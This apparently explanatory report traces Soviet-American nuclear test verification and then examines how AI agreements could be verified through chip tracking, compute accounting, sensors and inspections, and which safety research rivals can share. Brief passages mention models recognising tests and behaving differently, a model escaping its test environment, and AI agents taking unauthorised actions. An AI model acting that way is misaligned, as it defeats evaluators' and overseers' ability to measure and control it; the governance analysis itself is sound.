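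At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran found a partner in Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. On 28 May, NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement to set up three stations around the main test site in each country, though Velikhov did not yet have government permission. When the Americans returned in early July with 20 tons of equipment, they learned that they could not travel to the site. To remove the obstacle, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that their research did not need to record weapons tests.

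The Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party backed the project on 9 July in a resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The committee also ordered an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. Cochran remembers that Velikhov never received all the permissions he needed, but the resolution shows that the party leadership had accepted the main idea by then. American researchers set up the first station the same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987).

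The three stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put seismometers in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect explosions of only a few tons on the test site. In September 1987 the two teams fired three large chemical explosions to test the equipment. Cochran (1989) explains in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that they wanted to learn how well high-frequency waves travelled in the region and how chemical explosions differed from nuclear ones and from earthquakes. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a ten-ton blast, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

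These recordings were most relevant to a complete test ban. A cavity that weakens an explosion's low-frequency waves by a factor of 70 probably weakens its high-frequency waves by a factor of ten at most, so nearby stations that record high frequencies make a muffled test much harder to hide. The project did less to settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, because settling it required nuclear explosions of known yield.

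The US government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. The State Department neither endorsed nor stopped the project. But the administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. A Soviet team due in November 1986 therefore had to help choose sites without seeing them. The administration later relented, and Velikhov led a delegation to Nevada, where the Americans set off a chemical explosion for the visitors.

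Government bodies gradually took over the private project. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network, with about 20 stations planned across Soviet territory. According to Cochran, the US Air Force later took over the funding and oversight of the original team's work.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987 to resolve the dispute over verification. Their solution was for each country to explode a bomb and let the other measure the explosion on site, according to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of an archive on cooperation between the laboratories. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Both explosions were to have yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. The first took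 place in Nevada on 17 August and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

Neither government had published the official measurements by the end of 1991, so the known results come from the press and from seismologists elsewhere. Van der Vink and Paine collected the figures for Nevada. Sykes cites newspaper reports of the on-site measurements of the explosion in Kazakhstan. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives a separate seismic estimate for that explosion.

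| Measurement (kilotons) | Nevada | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| On site, by CORRTEX or a similar method | 155 and 163 | 115 (American) and 122 (Soviet) |
| From seismic waves | 140 (Soviet) | 113 (Sykes and Ekstrom) |

In Nevada, the Americans' preferred method seemed to show that the United States had broken the treaty. The State Department said the explosion was within the limit. It was probably right, since both readings were well within the expected error for a test planned at 140 kilotons. But for years the US government had treated similar uncertainty about Soviet tests as evidence of cheating. In Kazakhstan, all three estimates fell within nine kilotons of one another, which supported the view that well-calibrated seismic stations could monitor compliance.

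The countries also gave each other the yields of five earlier tests. In 1989 Soviet scientists published a list of older yields, which Sykes included in the formula for the Soviet site. To check the list, Sykes also calculated the formula without it. The two versions were almost the same, and the published yields fitted the second one closely, which gave outsiders good reason to believe the Soviet numbers.

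In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification protocols. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, each country gained the right to measure the yield on site and to use designated seismic stations in the other's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The US Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September, and they came into force that December, 14 years after both countries began observing the limit. By then the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

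### What made agreement possible

Gorbachev's change of policy was most likely the main cause. His moratorium came nine months before the private agreement, and Velikhov could not have kept American instruments in Kazakhstan without the leadership's approval. Lab-to-Lab also attributes the official experiment to the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power. But Moscow had been willing to accept instruments before he took power. In 1979 it agreed to an American seismic station at Obninsk, and the United States withdrew its own offer after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

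Van der Vink and Paine attribute the long delay in ratification more to disputes within the US government about the value of limiting tests than to real disagreement about verification. This explains why good evidence for a larger correction had so little effect between 1977 and the late 1980s, but not why the Reagan administration, which still opposed a complete ban, agreed to a joint experiment in 1987. The administration may have agreed because the experiment let it show progress while testing continued. When the Bush administration later submitted the treaties, it stated that an unspecified period of implementation had to come before any further limits.

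*The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) makes the strongest claim for the private project, crediting it with breaking the deadlock in the negotiations. The paper also links the project to the finding that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. That gives the project too much credit, because Evernden and other seismologists had identified the bias behind the accusation in the early 1970s.

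NRDC's seismic stations showed that Soviet leaders would let foreigners install instruments near a nuclear test site, which made it harder to dismiss their offers as propaganda. NRDC believed this helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but congressional negotiators dropped the measure shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. The official experiment was built around CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method, and NRDC's seismologists had no formal part in it.

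The private project therefore probably made official cooperation easier and perhaps quicker, but there is little evidence that it was decisive. A private agreement with Velikhov might have achieved nothing under Brezhnev, and Gorbachev and Reagan might well have agreed on a joint experiment without Cochran. But once both governments wanted a treaty, they needed measurements that each side would trust, and the scientists in Nevada and Kazakhstan found them.

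Joint work also had effects beyond the treaty. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was getting to know American nuclear physicists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of these contacts helped the laboratories work together to secure nuclear material. By 2018 relations had deteriorated so far that neither government marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary, according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

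### A complete ban that is not in force

Domestic opposition did more than the verification protocols to end Soviet testing. In February 1989 two underground tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material, and a protest movement demanded that the government close the test site. The last test there took place that October. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and a year later the US Congress suspended American tests.

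The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including the small ones that are hardest to detect. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic stations outside the country being monitored could monitor tests above ten kilotons with high confidence. Most experts thought stations inside the country and strict rules for chemical explosions could lower that limit to about five kilotons. Below one or two kilotons, seismologists could not confidently tell a muffled test from the many small earthquakes and mining blasts. No network can detect every explosion, so a government has to judge whether the tests it might miss matter more than the ones the ban would prevent.

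To detect explosions, some stations in the treaty's International Monitoring System record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, while others collect radioactive particles and gases. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* reports that 84 per cent of the 80 stations planned for detecting radioactive particles had been installed by 2017. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

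The treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own weapons again. China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations operate anyway, but until the treaty takes effect, nobody can use it to inspect a suspicious site.

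## How compliance with an AI commitment could be checked

A training run sends out no signal comparable to the seismic waves that reveal a nuclear explosion in another country. A government checking a rival's AI commitments therefore has to start from what the rival declares and look for ways to confirm it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that a developer produced its declared models in the way it describes, that the test results for those models are genuine, that known data centres have done no undeclared work, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre.

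Most proposals begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months and they can't be copied the way software can. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, describes compute as one of the most promising places to check on developers.

### Counting the chips

Each party would first declare its data centres and the chips in them. The other could compare that declaration with manufacturers' records, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and only three make the fast memory these chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Records are less helpful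 for chips that China makes itself, because China keeps those records, so an agreement would also need inspectors in Chinese chip factories.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where AI chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately, but it requires giving foreigners access to the building. Alternatively, a server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server.

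The timing method shows only roughly where a chip is. Each chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could send signed replies from somewhere else. Countries would need new chips that are better protected against tampering, or an extra processor with that protection beside each old chip.

### Accounting for the work

Counting a data centre's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what it is computing. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that an inspector can sample, but a finished computation may leave none. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records its jobs and shows that they leave too little chip time for a forbidden one.

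Inspectors have little margin for error when they account for a site's chip time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. In 90 days the site can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and inspectors account for 95 per cent of the chip time, the remaining 5 per cent is enough for a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴. To rule out a violation at that site, they have to account for almost 97 per cent.

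Inspectors can check the register of computing jobs by repeating some of them on a separate set of computers that both sides trust. If they pick a share *p* of the jobs at random and *k* entries are false, the chance of picking at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 300 entries are false, repeating 1 per cent of the jobs gives a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The trusted facility therefore needs far fewer computers than the data centre, provided that no single job is large enough to be a violation. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", since it would handle one side's code and data within reach of the other. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to pass as an honest job.

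Sensors could reveal suspicious work without access to the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. The software's accuracy fell when developers spread training across several providers, and power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. A state trying to cheat would also disguise its work, making it harder to identify than ordinary jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this case using recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, including recordings of training hidden inside a job declared as serving users.

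Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by limiting how fast chips can communicate. During training, groups of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips with only a slow connection to the outside. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours to send, if each parameter takes one byte. This method needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code, but researchers are weakening it by finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges.

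Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. The first three use equipment and the others depend on people.

| Layer | What it could detect | What a rival might learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Little if the security works; models and code if it fails | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
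| Taps on network cables | Undeclared traffic between chips | Data that passes between chips, unless a trusted device keeps it private | Adaptable to existing chips; methods of analysis unfinished |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated jobs | More computation than declared, or false records | Patterns of activity, plus code and data if the trusted computers leak | Adaptable to existing chips; sensors and trusted computers still needed |
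| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the whistleblower reveals | Ready to start |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Research secrets that slip out | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Whatever spies can obtain | In use by governments already |

Any layer of verification could in principle verify compliance on its own if it were complete, and several together would cover each other's gaps. But the layers that depend on people may fail together, because a government can staff a secret project with a few loyal employees. This makes whistleblowing less likely and interviews less useful, and gives foreign spies fewer people to recruit. The layers that use equipment do not depend on loyalty, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until research has made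 substantial progress.

### Looking for undeclared sites

None of this equipment helps at an undeclared data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for recording a cluster's network traffic, but excludes hidden computing power from its scope.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

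Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. That threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could still escape notice if a government hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

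The AI Futures Project estimated that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute from a future agreement if it began diverting chips a year beforehand, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate, before allowing for the chance of detection, is equal to 1.5 million H100s. If those chips could work together at the speed assumed above, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Such a small share would be a serious handicap for a country trying to overtake rivals who use the other 98 or 99 per cent, but its share of the world total is irrelevant if it only needs to build one dangerous model.

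### Judging the evidence

Evidence from these methods will often be ambiguous. A power reading may look like training when the chips are running a weather model. If software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of permitted jobs, a data centre that ran 1,000 of them would face about 50 false alarms. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm, such as rerunning the flagged job and then visiting the data centre. Without such rules, an official who opposes the agreement could present each error as cheating, as American officials did with Soviet nuclear tests.

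Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate can itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors who are locked out can then report a violation, even if they never learn what was inside.

Evidence of a violation also has to arrive while other countries can still respond. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that even a delay of several days could be too long if AI systems are by then rapidly designing better successors. A country that cheated might finish developing those successors, or copy its model elsewhere, before others could react. An agreement that starts before AI reaches that stage leaves more time to investigate.

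### Three designs for an inspection system

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, on progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check.

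The draft would require clusters of 16 or more H100-equivalents to be registered and monitored. At the speed used above, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The registration rule therefore covers clusters that are far too small to break the main limit alone but could break it together. Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban a new run of that size.

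Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI development continue under supervision. The project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments use the plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan, the countries would locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each side could send auditors to the other's sites, and other auditors would track new chips from the factory. Companies could still train models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same pace.

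The planners themselves estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. These estimates suggest that the equipment would be a minor expense, but they leave out the value of any secrets that inspectors learn.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose "whole-lab inspection", which would put foreign inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, question employees, and visit the machines. They could also use AI agents to search the records for suspicious activity. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so they have much of the evidence inspectors would need.

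| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Size of training runs, plus some research | Ability of models, under a shared and rising ceiling | Whatever the governments choose, such as limits on AI that does AI research |
| What inspectors watch | Clusters of 16 or more H100-equivalents | Licensed data centres with nearly all chips | Companies' staff, records, code and chips |
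| New technology | Useful for private checks on chip use | One to two years of development | None required |
| Greatest difficulty | Finding very small clusters | Building equipment that both sides trust | Exposing secrets to a rival |

The two countries could also use the designs one after another. Inspectors might start work inside companies during a crisis, and equipment could replace some of them once it was ready.

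### Whether inspectors could start now

Choussat and Khoja think the search for perfect equipment has become an excuse for delay. They argue that an inspector who reads the logs and stands beside the staff would be unlikely to miss a large unauthorised training run. Inspectors could also check compliance with rules for which no sensor exists, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They find that most of the technical methods need years of research, but physical access can often replace them.

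The opposing view is that governments and companies will not give a rival so much access. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues for new tools that would let them show compliance without exposing their secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspection would reveal little that a determined spy could not get, because the secrets are already leaking. Employees change companies and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks.

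That reply goes too far, because inspectors with permission to read everything can look for exactly what their own country lacks, while a spy gets some files and may be caught. The leading country would also lose more than the follower, and in Gan's model faster diffusion shortens the time available to respond to a breakout. Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads, but the warhead inspectors did not read the weapon designs.

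Inspection is possible without new hardware, but only for governments that fear AI more than they fear losing secrets to a rival. Other governments could start with chip counts and cameras, which reveal much less, while engineers work on ways to check what the chips are doing without exposing secrets.

Monitoring equipment would not remove the need for trust. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes that Plan A is "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. The parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. Friedman also reports that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. That makes a preparation time of one to two years look optimistic.

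### Which methods suit which commitment

Chip accounting is suited to checking limits on AI development, because a limit on training is partly a limit on how much computation a country performs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that totals alone are probably not enough, so inspectors would also need some evidence about individual computing jobs.

Counting chips is almost useless for checking a commitment to report incidents, because a model can escape from its test environment without using more computing power than the company declared. The most likely source of evidence is an employee who knows about the incident, so whistleblower programmes and interviews are the most suitable checks. Inspectors with access to the whole lab could compare a country's reports with the companies' internal logs, but few governments would accept such inspections just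 to verify a hotline agreement.

Under a testing commitment, inspectors need to know that the model they tested is the one the company later releases, and the company needs to know that the inspectors will not steal it. Some chips already have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the model's weights hidden. This area could also confirm that the weights in use match those that passed the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a major state.

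Even if that security works, the test may not measure the danger. A chip count has a correct answer, but when a model shows no ability to design a pathogen in a test, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

Limits on how AI is used are even harder to check, especially in the armed forces. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in major military decisions, but neither side explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An inspector would have to see how a command system operates, which an army would be very reluctant to show a rival. A software update could remove the human's role the day after the inspection. An officer might also approve every recommendation without thinking, which would satisfy the wording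 of the promise but not its purpose.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts can measure missiles against objective standards, but that no equivalent measurement can yet show whether an AI system will cause harm. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, but severe political barriers to detailed rules on weapons that use AI.

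### What better algorithms do to a threshold

A fixed limit on training operations becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶/6²) in two years. The table shows how long that training would take on H100s at the speed used above, if small groups of chips could handle the model.

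| Years from now | Operations needed | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips | With 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 5 hours | 2 days | 22 days |

Today, a country trying to cheat would need a site roughly large enough for satellites to spot if it wanted that ability within a year. In two years, a site with 1,000 chips could produce it in under three months, and the site might look like a supermarket from above. After about 2.6 years, acquiring the ability would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, so a country could do it without breaking that rule.

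Sixfold is an average, and the table exaggerates the danger if some of the improvements work only in very large training runs. But the trend is clear, and limits based on computation may already be out of date. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would have allowed them, because they would ban only training above 10²⁷ operations. Both proposals would, however, require a licence from 10²⁵.

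Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the computation behind Claude models had usually been too high. This is a problem for inspectors, who cannot work out the size of a training run from the quality of the finished model. They have to measure the computation as it happens or rely on the company's records.

Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but each cut would bring smaller sites within the rules, and those are the hardest to find. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by restricting research on better algorithms and by setting a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training that refines an existing model. Plan A also tries to slow such research while allowing computing power to grow. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* replies that someone may still discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wants to restrict the publication of advances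 as well. Such rules would be hard to enforce, because a researcher can test an idea on a few chips and pass it on in conversation.

Limits on chips would still slow a country down. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas and to train the final model. Chip controls therefore seem better suited to delaying dangerous systems for a few years than to preventing them indefinitely. A longer-lasting agreement would have to limit what models can do, so it would depend on testing.

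### Who is building the tools

Most work on verification is still limited to designs and small trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of H200 chips and reruns some of the computations to check them. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the results more useful than a company's own demonstration. Monitoring a rack is much easier than monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips controlled by a hostile government.

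Demand for tools to check compliance grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants national AI institutes to jointly develop technical capacity for verification. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in China wrote *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) in response to reports that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in British tests.

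American and Chinese experts have started to write about verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, examines how to turn broad promises into claims that can be checked, and how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. According to the study, the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. No American-Chinese team seems to be building or testing equipment yet.

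A joint team from the two countries would address a problem that neither can solve alone, since each would suspect a hidden weakness in a device the other had made. American and Soviet scientists dealt with a similar suspicion by measuring the same nuclear explosions, each side with its own instruments. For AI, the two sides could attach their own sensors to one rack of chips, let a third party hide a training job among ordinary work, and see whether both found it. The trial could use an open-weight model, so neither country would have to bring a secret one.

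## Which safety research rivals can share without helping each other compete

Each side would learn something about the other's engineering even from a trial that used only one rack of chips and a public model, and other joint projects would reveal far more. Bucknall and colleagues show that American safety researchers already write more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Governments therefore have to decide which of this work to encourage and which to stop. The paper sets out four risks of working with a rival and applies them to four areas of research.

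### The four risks

Joint safety research can make AI more powerful everywhere, a side effect researchers call a capability externality. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. This method made chatbots less likely to produce harmful text, but also much more useful. A leading country that wanted such a gain for itself would rather work alone, and a government that feared the new abilities might want nobody to do the research.

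Cooperation can also help the weaker rival catch up. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and the follower scores 80. A new method that adds 10 points to both leaves the gap at 20. If the leader already knew the method, only the follower gains, and the gap shrinks to 10. The follower might learn the method from the joint results, or from the people and computers it gets access to during the project.

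Some projects expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, studying how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. Finally, a hostile partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or use borrowed computers to build something dangerous.

Universities and companies already screen foreign partners by checking names against sanctions lists, looking for military links and consulting lists of controlled goods. Bucknall and colleagues find that the guidance on such screening rarely deals with the details of a particular technology, so it does little to help a researcher tell a harmless AI safety project from a risky one.

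### Why verification and protocols come out ahead

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the tool only confirms known facts | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Low if they avoid security topics | No direct route, but states may bend standards in their favour |
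| Shared infrastructure | Possible, though probably a small gain | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Real for methods that draw out a model's full ability | High for hacking and weapons, low for bias | Low for shared questions, higher with access to models |

A verification tool usually confirms what a developer has already declared. If a company reports that it trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, a device that checks the number does not help anyone build a better model. Negotiators can also limit what the tool reveals. The Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand or provide its own aircraft for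 the flight.

Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, is an exception because it could uncover properties of a model that the developers did not know about. Monitoring devices built into chips are another, because designing one requires close knowledge of the chip. The partners could reduce the danger of a backdoor by publishing the design of their tools and paying outsiders who find flaws.

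Protocols, which are written procedures and statements of good practice, mostly record what all the parties already know, so there is less to leak. Negotiators can start from the safety frameworks that leading American developers have published and the voluntary safety commitments that a group of Chinese developers has signed. The main danger is political. World trade rules require countries to use international standards, to stop them from favouring their own firms. China has sometimes used this rule to hold foreign companies to standards that Chinese firms had largely pushed through. Bucknall and colleagues consider such cases exceptional.

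Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A jointly owned computing cluster could support safety experiments on very large models, but a partner could also use it to train a harmful one. But two public software tools for testing models, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, reveal little about either country.

These grades come from reasoning about each area, because there is no record of past leaks to measure. The paper also leaves the benefits of each area for later research, and counting them could change the ranking. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new, so they may also add the least to safety. Evaluations are riskier to share, but a testing commitment cannot work without them. The good grade for verification applies mainly to designing the tools. Using them inside a rival's data centre exposes much more, as the dispute over whole-lab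 inspection showed.

### An incident form and a biological weapons test

Two cases show most clearly how a safe project differs from a dangerous one. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree on a form for reporting AI incidents. The form covers the date, the type of system, what went wrong, the harm done and whether the developer has contained the problem. Officials also agree on how serious an incident must be to require a report, and who receives the report.

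A blank incident report form reveals no secrets, can't help a rival improve its models, and contains no software that could hide a backdoor. Completed forms are more sensitive. If a country reports that an unreleased model has broken out of its test environment, its rival learns that the model exists and is good at hacking. But the governments can leave out such details, or share them only for incidents above a certain severity. Even a common definition of an incident would be useful, because each country could then collect reports at home that the other could understand. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

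A test for biological weapons knowledge is much harder to share safely. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, specialists have to ask it about the steps where an amateur would fail, and they need the correct answers to mark its responses. Together, the questions and answers would help anyone who wanted to make the weapon, and would show a rival what the other country's defence scientists know.

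The testers also have to get the model's best performance, and methods for doing so can make models better at other tasks. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since written that instruction into some reasoning models. If a joint test led to another discovery like that, both countries could use it to build stronger systems. A reliable score would also give a target to anyone trying to train a model that is good at making weapons. If the partners test each other's models directly, each needs privileged access to systems that the other wants to protect.

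One way to reduce these risks is to test a model in a secure environment that keeps the questions private, which early trials suggest is possible. Another is for the two countries to practise together on harmless laboratory tasks until their methods give the same results. Each would then test its own models with its own secret questions and tell the other only the outcome. Neither could check the other's report, so this arrangement would not be enough for a bargain in which each side's restraint depends on the other's results.

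### The locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans did this because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

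China and Pakistan did not get the same help. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing the technology with China in the 1990s, and the Bush administration against sharing it with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Officials in both administrations feared that the locks would teach the other country too much about American weapons. By then engineers had built the locks much more deeply into the warhead, so it was harder to explain the locks without explaining the warhead. Pakistan also worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States paid for other security equipment and training instead.

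The wish to prevent an unauthorised explosion was just as strong in the later cases, and Pakistan was not an enemy. The difference was how much the help would reveal. The Soviet Union had also received only an idea, from which its engineers could build their own locks, so they had less reason to fear a hidden switch.

The closest equivalent in AI may be a method for protecting a model's weights from theft. Each country would be safer if criminals could not steal the other's most dangerous models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on common technical standards for this but keep their own defences secret, as they already do under international standards for encryption equipment. They also think a state could share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Such a technique would resemble the early locks if a few pages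 were enough to explain it, and the later ones if it worked only with the developer's own training code.

### Who has tested models together

So far, national AI institutes have tested models only with friendly countries. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, as they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, without China as a member. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

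Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which used both Inspect and Moonshot. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering questions about a text. Bucknall and colleagues would consider all of these subjects fairly safe to share. Only the American and British institutes, whose governments have exchanged military secrets for decades, tested closed models together for abilities in biology and hacking.

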